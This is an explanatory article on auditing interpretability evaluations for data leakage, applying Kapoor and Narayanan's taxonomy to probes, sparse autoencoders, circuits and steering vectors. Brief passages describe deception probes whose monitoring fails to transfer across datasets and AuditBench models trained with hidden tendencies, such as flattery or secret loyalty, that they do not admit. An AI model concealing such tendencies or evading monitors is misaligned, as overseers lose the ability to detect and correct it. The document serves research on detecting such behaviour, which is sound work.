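# Auditing interpretability evaluations for data leakage

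## What data leakage is, and what interpretability methods are scored on

Data leakage is a flaw in collecting, splitting or processing data that lets a score benefit from information that would be unavailable in the situation the score is used to make claims about. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers usually fit a model to one set of examples, the training data, and measure its performance on another, the test data, which stand in for cases nobody has seen. If the model is exposed to information about the test data before the test, or if the test data differ from the cases the claim concerns, the score is usually too high, and readers cannot detect the flaw from the score alone.

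Interpretability research, which tries to explain what neural networks compute internally, relies on similar evidence. A researcher trains or constructs something, such as a classifier, a direction, or a list of components, and reports how well it performs on a set of inputs.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, caused by how the data were collected, sampled or pre-processed. The relationship is spurious because it does not exist in the population the researcher is making a claim about. Their paper covers only science that uses a model's performance as evidence for a claim about the world, and excludes research that develops new machine learning methods. Interpretability papers often do both, proposing a method and treating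 its score as evidence about a network. Kapoor and Narayanan do not cover interpretability, so applying their taxonomy of leakage to it is an inference from their work.

### The eight types

Four of the eight types come from poor separation of training and test data. The simplest is having no test set, so researchers score a model on the examples they fitted it to, and it can do well by memorising them. Joint pre-processing means preparing all the data before splitting them. For example, researchers may balance a dataset by oversampling, which generates extra cases of a rare class. If they do this before the split, cases derived from training examples end up in the test set. Feature selection on all the data means choosing the inputs that best predict the outcome across the whole dataset, including the test portion. The fourth type is duplicates, where the same record appears in both the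 training and test sets.

Illegitimate features are a separate class of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. Someone who takes the drugs already has the diagnosis, so the prediction is trivial, and the information would not exist for a new patient. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the task, and judging it takes knowledge of the subject, so Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this class.

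The remaining three types arise when the test data do not come from the population of interest. Temporal leakage occurs in forecasting when some test data are older than the training data, so the model has trained on data from after the events it is tested on. Dependence between samples occurs when training and test data share a source. In a study of tissue images, the researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images from the same patients in both training and test data. This dependence is harmless only if the claim is about a population with the same dependence. Sampling bias, which earlier catalogues did not count as leakage, occurs when the test data represent the population poorly. For example, a study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

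Other papers approach leakage differently. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gave an early overview of the errors and ways to avoid them, written largely with engineering and prediction contests in mind. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) divides leakage by its route: rows that share a source, features that nearly duplicate one another across the split, or an evaluator who queries the same test set repeatedly.

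### How many papers the reviews found

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which other researchers had documented leakage in 294 papers. Their earlier preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), listed 329 papers from 20 reviews. Revised counts for individual reviews may explain the drop. The later list on their Princeton University project page, which has the same title as the preprint, gives 16 affected papers for a radiology review and 22 for a computer security review, where the preprint gave 62 and 30. By May 2024, that list had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, which together reported leakage in 648 papers.

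In Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, all 15 papers in a review of research on family relations lacked a split between training and test data. In clinical epidemiology, 48 of 71 papers had selected features on all the data, and in law, 156 of 171 had some mixture of illegitimate features, temporal leakage and dependent samples. These figures do not give a rate for science at large, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. They also call their total a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The survey does not cover interpretability, so it cannot show how common leakage is there.

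### The civil war study

To see how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Political scientists had begun to replace logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, with more flexible models such as random forests, which average many decision trees. Several papers reported near-perfect predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan searched work published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124 papers. Of these, 15 predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared complete code and data. They found errors only in the four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

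Three of the four report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (here, a country and year in which a war began) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The fourth, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), reports accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

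| Paper | Score | Complex model, reported → corrected | Best logistic regression, reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | AUC | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | Accuracy | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

Wang's gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Logistic regression outperformed the complex models in the papers by Muchlinski and colleagues and by Colaresi and Mahmood. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's complex model still leads by 0.002, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't count this as an advantage. Neither that model nor logistic regression beats the rule "predict whatever happened last year", which is right 97.5% of the time.

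Kapoor and Narayanan explain how the leak worked in the appendix to their preprint. Muchlinski and colleagues tested on a dataset in which more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were empty in every row. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a procedure that took the outcome as an input, so the filled-in test values contained information about the outcome. For example, the values for agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy overlapped heavily between war and peace in the original data, but the filled-in values fell into two separate ranges. The leak helped the random forest more than logistic regression, because a random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, while the output of logistic regression can only rise or only fall as an input grows. Colaresi and Mahmood later reused the filled-in data,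 as did Wang. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake by including stand-ins for the outcome among their inputs, such as the estimated duration of the war, which has a value only if a war began.

So leakage can change which method wins, as well as how well the winner appears to perform. This matters for interpretability because many papers rely on comparisons between methods. Leakage is also hard for outsiders to detect. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues missed the error, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers alone. This is one reason they propose "model info sheets", a questionnaire for authors.

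### What interpretability researchers fit, and what they score

In interpretability, a method's output takes the place of the model, and the kind of output varies by method. Fitting data are the data a researcher uses to train or construct that output, and scoring data are the data used to compute its reported score. Scoring data are held-out data only if they were not used for fitting, selection or tuning.

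Most of the methods start from activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds its output to.

#### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts some property of the text or of the model's state from activations. The researcher fits one weight for each number in the activation vector, then scores the probe's predictions on labelled examples, often by AUC.

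Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. They put each of about 200 short factual statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probe to classify from the activations which instruction the model had received. They then scored the probe on ten separate datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. With the standard pair of instructions, the mean AUC was 0.689, and on one dataset it was 0.374, worse than guessing. For comparison, they fitted new probes to 80% of each scoring dataset and tested them on the other 20%. These probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

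Both results come from examples the probe had not seen. The higher one measures only whether a probe can separate honest from deceptive answers within one dataset, so it would be badly misleading as evidence for a general lie detector.

AUC also does not account for the threshold above which a monitor raises an alarm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, fitted on a base model, kept a similar AUC on two of its successors, but that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

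#### Dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, it turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$ and then back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit with its own direction (a column of $W_D$), and the entry gives how strongly that latent fires on the token. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

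$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises firing, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The fitting data are unlabelled activations from a large body of text. Researchers hope the resulting latents match concepts a person can recognise.

Researchers score dictionaries by proxy because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. They count how many latents fire per token. They also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict which other passages will make it fire. In $k$-sparse probing, researchers pick the $k$ latents whose activations differ most between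 examples with and without a concept, and train a probe on only those. In other tests, they remove latents and check whether related concepts stay intact.

Several of these tests include their own fitting step, such as choosing latents, training a probe or writing a description, which also uses data. A researcher can keep the dictionary's training text separate from the test data and still leak test data into this step.

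A bad proxy can mislead without any leakage. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench evaluations and rejected two. One was targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents most important to one class and checks whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. When Chanin removed 500 latents, the score fell as the dictionary was trained for longer. With 50 latents, the average score on one standard dictionary was 0.094, but two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise, so a moderate leak would go undetected.

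#### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out some task. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. One widely studied task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour on the task remains when only the circuit is left intact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, write it as

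$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. The quantity $m$ measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer over the one that would be right for an altered version of the prompt. In their main approach, ablating a component means replacing its value with the one it has on the altered prompt. Suppose the full network's preference is 3, the fully ablated network's is −1 and the circuit's is 2. Then $f = (2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

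Because larger circuits can score well more easily, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The area under the curve (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is larger when the circuit contains components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 (the integrated circuit-model distance) is smaller when the circuit closely matches the full model, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that was built on MIB and kept both measures.

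Here, the researcher fits the choice of connections. MIB provides training prompts for finding the circuit, validation prompts for tuning the method, a public test set, and a private test set that entrants never see. Faithfulness then measures the chosen circuit on test prompts. The score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes in procedure often shift the score significantly. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the ablation method and prompts used.

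#### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the common recipe described by Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, they collect $N$ pairs of responses to the same prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and average the difference in activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

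While the model runs, researchers add $\alpha v$ at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They compute the vector $v$ directly from the pairs, but they must choose the layer and the strength. If they choose these by looking at the final score, they have fitted them to the scoring data. For multiple-choice questions, Hundia and colleagues used 300 examples to build each vector and 50 to choose among 22 layers and five strengths. They used another 50 to measure the reported accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the steered model gave the intended answer. In one model, steering for a preference for short-term rewards raised that share from 0.24 to 0.98.

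#### Ground-truth testbeds

A ground-truth testbed is a model or synthetic dataset whose features or mechanism are known because someone built them in. This lets researchers check an interpretability method's results against known answers, which they don't have for ordinary language models.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests dictionaries on artificial activations generated from 16,384 planted feature directions, about 34 of which fire at a time. Researchers train a dictionary of 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They then score it on how closely its directions match the planted ones, how well its latents fire when the matching features do, and how much of the activations' variance it reconstructs. One variant, which picks its latents one after another, improved reconstruction without learning the planted features, so good reconstruction alone is weak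 evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

Researchers can create a known circuit by compiling a program directly into a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but most of the resulting weights are zero and the network looks little like a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, penalising any influence that components outside the circuit had on the output. Circuit-finding methods are then scored on how well they recover the known circuit.

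In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours rather than mechanisms. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering deference or a secret political loyalty, that the model does not admit when asked. An automated investigator tries to find the tendency with different tools, which are scored by its success rate. The fitting here is easy to overlook because it consists of choosing tools, prompts and settings after seeing results on these same models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

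## Stating the claim and finding what plays the part of training and test data

An audit for leakage starts with the claim, because the claim determines which data count as unseen. Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on the researcher, who has to argue that the test data come from the population of interest. They note that most papers in machine-learning-based science don't make this argument.

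The claim behind an interpretability result can be stated in one sentence that names the model, the inputs, the property and the use. A made-up example is "In Gemma 2 9B, on English customer emails, latent 512 of this dictionary fires on complaints, reliably enough to send them to a human." The shorter version, "this latent detects complaints", omits the model, the inputs and the use.

### What "this latent detects X" can mean

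Suppose a researcher has 200 emails, half of them complaints, and searches a dictionary for the latent that best separates the two halves.

If the claim is only about those 200 emails, it is a description. The researcher has checked every case it covers, so there is nothing to hold out, and it doesn't matter that the researcher used the same emails to pick the latent.

If the claim is about Gemma 2 9B, it covers every customer email the model might be given, and the 200 emails are only a sample. The search used those 200, so they are training data, and the score has to come from other emails.

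If the claim is about models nobody has examined yet, each model is one data point, so a study of one model has a sample size of one, however many emails the researcher collects. The claim also needs a rule for recognising "this latent" in another model, which will have a different dictionary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings carry over from one model to another. Its own evidence is fairly encouraging, because developmental milestones were consistent between training runs that differed only in random seed and correlated strongly across models.

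The property and the use matter as much as the population. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

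Claims about circuits need still more detail. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a short logical proof, some with all their weights and some with most weights held at zero. They then checked whether two such models used the same attention heads. The overlap was high when a fixed rule picked the top ten heads, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Whether the two models shared a circuit therefore depended on how ties were broken, which a reader probably wouldn't think to ask about.

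### How often claims and metrics part ways

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tries to find out how often papers leave such gaps. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. In activation patching, for example, researchers replace a component's activation with its value on another prompt and measure how the output changes. To conclude that the component normally produces the behavior, they have to assume that the replacement didn't activate a parallel pathway that is usually inactive, and finding a large effect doesn't test that assumption.

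Anyone who makes a claim about a single latent similarly assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the latents in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a metric such as faithfulness to support causal claims without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated them, and both were critiques of such metrics. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders also found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used a metric in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

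These counts are not prevalence estimates. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The two coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so "none of 30" doesn't establish that the full papers lack such a section. Their agreement was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether a metric replaced them.

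In a separate audit, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could interpret 53.5% of the claims as stronger than the methods support. The figure drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Language models did most of the coding, and Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

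Neither audit looked for leakage. But if a paper's claim is unclear, readers can't work out which data should have been held out.

### Which data reach each stage

With the claim written down, the auditor lists every stage at which data enter:

- Pretraining: the text that the studied model learned from, and the text behind any other language model in the pipeline.
- Fitting: the activations or labelled prompts that produced the dictionary, probe, circuit or steering vector.
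- Selection: the data behind the choice of which latents, components or examples to report.
- Tuning: the data behind settings such as the layer, the threshold or the steering strength.
- Explanation: the passages that a language model read before it described a latent.
- Scoring: the data behind the reported number, and anything else the scorer could read.

For each stage, the auditor notes which examples reached it and whether any of them, or close relatives, turn up again at scoring.

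Some papers make the split easy to find. In *C²R* (2026), one language model described each latent from 15 samples, and another predicted whether the latent would fire on 15 unseen samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar separation between explanation and scoring. For its probes, the researchers used only the training portion to pick the 20 latents that carried the most information about the labels. They also had two language models swap the roles of explainer and scorer. In one of the models they studied, their change to the dictionary raised the AUC of the explanations by 0.18 with one assignment of roles and by 0.07 with the other.

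Other overlaps are visible only in the code. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined delphi, a public pipeline that describes latents and scores the descriptions. Delphi draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent had also gone to the explainer.

Pretraining is the hardest stage to check. Chen used a commercial model, Jev, to predict where neurons fire from explanations OpenAI published in 2023. Jev's developer doesn't disclose its training data, so Chen could not rule out that the data included the answers. For another test, Chen computed activations that nobody had published, so those answers could not have been in the training data.

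### Counterparts of the eight types

The table below matches each type of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy to a fault in interpretability research. The matches are inferred from the taxonomy, which does not itself include them.

| Type of leakage | Inferred counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| No test set | A circuit's faithfulness on the same prompts that the researcher used to find it |
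| Joint pre-processing | An average activation, subtracted from every example, that includes the scoring data |
| Feature selection on all the data | A layer, latent or attention head picked for how well it separates the scoring examples |
| Duplicates | A passage that goes to the explainer and comes back as a test item |
| Illegitimate features | Wording or formatting that gives away the answer without the activations or the explanation |
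| Temporal leakage | A benchmark older than the training data of the language model that writes or judges the explanations |
| Dependence between samples | Two versions of one prompt, one in the fitting data and the other in the scoring data |
| Sampling bias | Test prompts or models that are simpler than those in the claim |

Leakage usually raises a score, but dependence between samples can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect whether a passage conflicts with what a model has memorised. The dataset pairs each example that has a conflict with one that doesn't. A random split of the rows often separated the pairs, so the test data contained near-copies of training examples with the opposite label. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, but 0.56 when the researchers kept pairs together. An auditor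 who looks only for suspiciously high scores would miss this fault, which could also lead a researcher to choose the wrong layer.

### Whether a taxonomy for predictive models applies

One objection to using Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy for interpretability is that they exclude methods research, noting that performance on a task can be interesting there even if no scientific claim depends on it. They also wrote the taxonomy for models that predict an outcome, and a circuit doesn't obviously predict anything.

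A circuit does make predictions, though, about the network it came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about a network, such as what it would output if a researcher ablated a given component. Let $a(q)$ be the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ a measure of the difference between them. The error of the explanation over all questions of interest, and its estimate from $n$ of them, are

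$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(a(q), S_e(q))\big], \qquad \hat{L}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D(a(q_j), S_e(q_j))$$

Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness both fit this form. For an explanation fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average. Now let $\hat{e}$ be the explanation with the lowest estimated error and $e^*$ the one with the lowest true error. In any sample $\hat{L}(\hat{e}) \le \hat{L}(e^*)$, so on average

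$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}(\hat{e})] \;\le\; L(e^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L(\hat{e})]$$

The error on the fitting questions therefore tends to be lower than the error on new questions. This standard result applies to a description of an attention head as well as to a model that predicts civil wars.

A paper that concludes from high faithfulness that a model performs a task in a certain way is making a scientific claim, even if it also proposes a new method. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the organisers of prediction contests keep the test data from entrants, while most scientists can see their whole dataset. Interpretability researchers can usually see their whole dataset too, unless they use a benchmark with a private test set, such as MIB.

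The objection holds for some work. A paper that claims only that one method beats another on a named benchmark makes no claim about a wider population, though it still has to keep the data used for fitting separate from the data used for scoring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That exemption seems reasonable as long as no one cites the result as a finding.

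### Whether a fixed model needs a new sample

An explanation of a single, fixed network usually still needs testing on new prompts, because the prompts it was tested on are usually only a sample. A fair test of the objection that a fixed network makes new tests unnecessary requires a case with no sampling.

*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) studies transformers with about 12,000 parameters, trained on tasks such as modular addition of two digits. There are only about 100 possible inputs, and Ootani runs all of them. Suppose a researcher uses every input to find a circuit, then reports that the circuit matches the model's output on every input. The same data is used for fitting and scoring, but this does no harm because the claim covers only those inputs.

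Even then, the score supports only a narrow claim. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search of a small network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, each with an average of 535.8 possible interpretations as logic gates. The claim "this circuit computes XOR" was true of all 85, so a perfect score could not show which of them, if any, was the network's mechanism.

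Listing every input also quickly becomes impossible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the list. The researchers used one to guarantee an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes, without sampling prompts. For most claims about language models, researchers have neither a full list nor a proof.

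The objection fails when the claim is about a method. A researcher could adjust a circuit-finding method until it recovers the known circuit in one tiny model. The result would be true of that model, but it would be little evidence that the method can find an unknown circuit in another. The sample for a claim about a method consists of models, so testing more prompts on each model doesn't enlarge it. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of their transformers with known circuits. This distinguished ACDC from one of the other methods (p ≈ 0.0004) but not from another (p ≈ 0.10).

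Ootani's results show that findings can fail to carry over to newly trained models even when researchers have run every input. An earlier study of the 12,000-parameter models looked at grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Grokking was most common at a moderate level of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, and less common at higher levels. Ootani fixed the criteria in advance and trained new models from scratch with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. The drop at high weight decay didn't appear at any size, including the original one. Two other findings, both based on quantities computed from the task itself, held at all three sizes.

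In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers, each a small transformer paired with a task. They held out whole pairs, as a claim about a method requires, using 25 to choose among 46 configurations and another 16 for the final score. They kept related pairs on the same side of the split. The chosen configuration reached a median AUC of 0.946 at identifying which connections belonged to the circuit. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to artificial models of this kind.

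A method that fits a new explainer to each of the 16 models reached 0.950. Fitting to the test models is legitimate here because the explainer learns only to preserve a model's output, and the score depends on the known circuit, which the fitting doesn't use.

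## Keeping the data a method was fitted to out of the data that scores it

### Dictionaries scored on training activations

After training a dictionary, a researcher already has a large store of activations, and the quickest way to score the dictionary is to run it on them again. The score then measures performance on the fitting data, but the claim is usually about text the dictionary has never processed. In Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, this is the simplest type of leakage, the lack of a test set.

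The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation, $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0. The inflation from scoring on training data should depend on how many times the dictionary was trained on each activation.

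Large dictionaries for language models are often trained on each activation only once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, trained in one pass over 136 billion tokens. A single pass gives the dictionary little opportunity to memorise particular activations. If the researcher records the loss on each batch before updating the weights, the dictionary has not yet trained on that batch, so the last few losses in the training log are close to a held-out score. They aren't fully held out, because researchers usually shuffle activations from many documents together, and a late batch can contain activations from tokens next to those in an earlier batch.

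Some of the first dictionaries for language models were close to this case too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained its dictionaries on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes. Research on image models often uses much smaller collections and repeats them many times. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trained its dictionaries for 50 passes, and *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trained for 200. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used 100 passes over activations from about 8,000 photographs, with 49 activations per photograph. All three papers set validation data aside.

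*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) varies repetition directly by fixing the total amount of training and changing how many of the activations are distinct. The table compares its two extremes of repetition, for a dictionary of about 64,000 latents, with the two dictionaries above whose sizes are known.

| Dictionary | Distinct activations | Passes | Distinct activations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
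| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 136 billion | 1 | about 65,000 |
| *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, most varied data | 128 million | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Sharma | 392,000 | 100 | about 48 |
| *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, most repeated data | 1 million | 128 | about 16 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since several latents fire on each activation. But a latent trained on a few dozen examples, each repeated a hundred times, can fit the quirks of those examples in a way that a latent trained on thousands cannot.

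Few published figures compare a dictionary's reconstruction of its training activations with its reconstruction of held-out ones, so the usual size of the inflation is unknown. The nearest evidence, from *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, is indirect. The explained variance of its 64,000-latent dictionary was 0.665 with 128 million distinct activations and 0.586 with 1 million. For a dictionary a quarter of the size, it was 0.639 and 0.580. Repetition therefore lowered the larger dictionary's explained variance more, which is consistent with overfitting. But these figures come from dictionaries trained on different data, so they don't show how much better any one dictionary reconstructs its own training activations than held-out ones.

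*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that overfitting in language models grew steadily worse once researchers repeated the training text more than about eight times. At high repetition, the training loss approached zero while the loss on validation text rose. The effect was stronger in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters on each token. A dictionary also uses only a few latents per token, so it might overfit repeated data in the same way, although it is a much simpler network with a different task.

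Many passes over the training data don't guarantee a large gap between training and test scores, though. Sharma reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test photographs. Explained variance can't exceed 1, so the score on the training photographs can be at most 0.0022 higher, even after 100 passes. The gap could be much larger for a dictionary that explains only 60% of the variance.

The fix is to set text aside before training and report scores on both the training text and the held-out text. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) scored dictionaries on the validation file of the Pile, a public text collection, after training them on other text. Across eight training runs, the dictionaries left about 11% of the variance unexplained at one layer and between 15% and 16% at the next. Li also took only one token position from each 2,048-token passage,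 so that no two scored activations came from the same passage.

### Duplicated text and shared normalisation

Setting text aside doesn't help if copies of it remain in the training data, and web text is full of copies, such as software licences, cookie notices and syndicated news. Suppose a passage occurs $r$ times in a corpus and the researcher holds out each copy with probability $h$. The chance that a held-out copy has at least one twin in the training data is

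$$1 - h^{\,r-1}$$

If the researcher holds out 1% of the corpus at random, a held-out passage that occurs twice in the corpus has a 99% chance of having its other copy in the data used for fitting. A language model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text from the same starting point, so the two copies can produce identical activations. A latent that has memorised one software licence would therefore fire on the held-out copy and appear to generalise.

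Researchers can remove duplicates before they split the corpus, or put all copies of a passage on the same side of the split. A program can find exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each document. Near-copies take more work to find because the program has to look for long runs of shared words. Even after these steps, the first token of each passage can still produce duplicate activations. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's activation depends only on that token, so it is identical in all passages that open with the same marker. The simplest fix is to leave that position out.

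Normalisation can also connect the two sides. Researchers commonly subtract the mean activation before they fit a dictionary or probe, and if they compute the mean over all the data, the scoring data have influenced the fitting. For the mean alone, the effect is easy to estimate. If one entry of the activation vector has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean over $n$ independent training examples and the mean over all $N$ examples typically differ by

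$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}}$$

With a million activations, 1% of them held out, this is about $0.0001\sigma$, too small to matter. With 100 labelled prompts, 20 of them held out, it is $0.05\sigma$. More elaborate steps, such as whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions vary equally, require estimating many more numbers and can leak more on a small dataset.

Keeping evaluation data out of the normalization statistics takes little extra work. Sharma computed the mean from the training activations and subtracted the same mean at every later stage. Li took both the mean and the scale from a separate sample set aside before training.

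### Why rare latents tempt researchers back to the training data

Researchers have a practical reason to score dictionaries on training data, which is that a rare latent may never fire in a smaller held-out set. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about 100 times in a billion training tokens, enough for someone to see what the passages have in common. In a held-out set of a million tokens, it would fire 0.1 times on average and has about a 90% chance of never firing.

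A small held-out set can make a working latent look dead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained on 200,000 tokens and counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a held-out set of 5,000. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about 20 times in training but have a 61% chance of not firing on the held-out set. The set was large enough to measure average reconstruction error, but too small to tell rare latents from dead ones. Li's 512 positions are also too few for this, because with 32 of 16,384 latents firing at each position, the average latent fires only once.

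The less often a latent fires, the larger the held-out set must be. If the latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a set of $\lambda/p$ tokens will contain $\lambda$ firings on average. The table applies this to a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, treating the firings as independent.

| What the researcher wants | Expected firings needed | Held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least one firing | 3 | 30 million |
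| A 95% chance of at least ten firings | 15.7 | 157 million |
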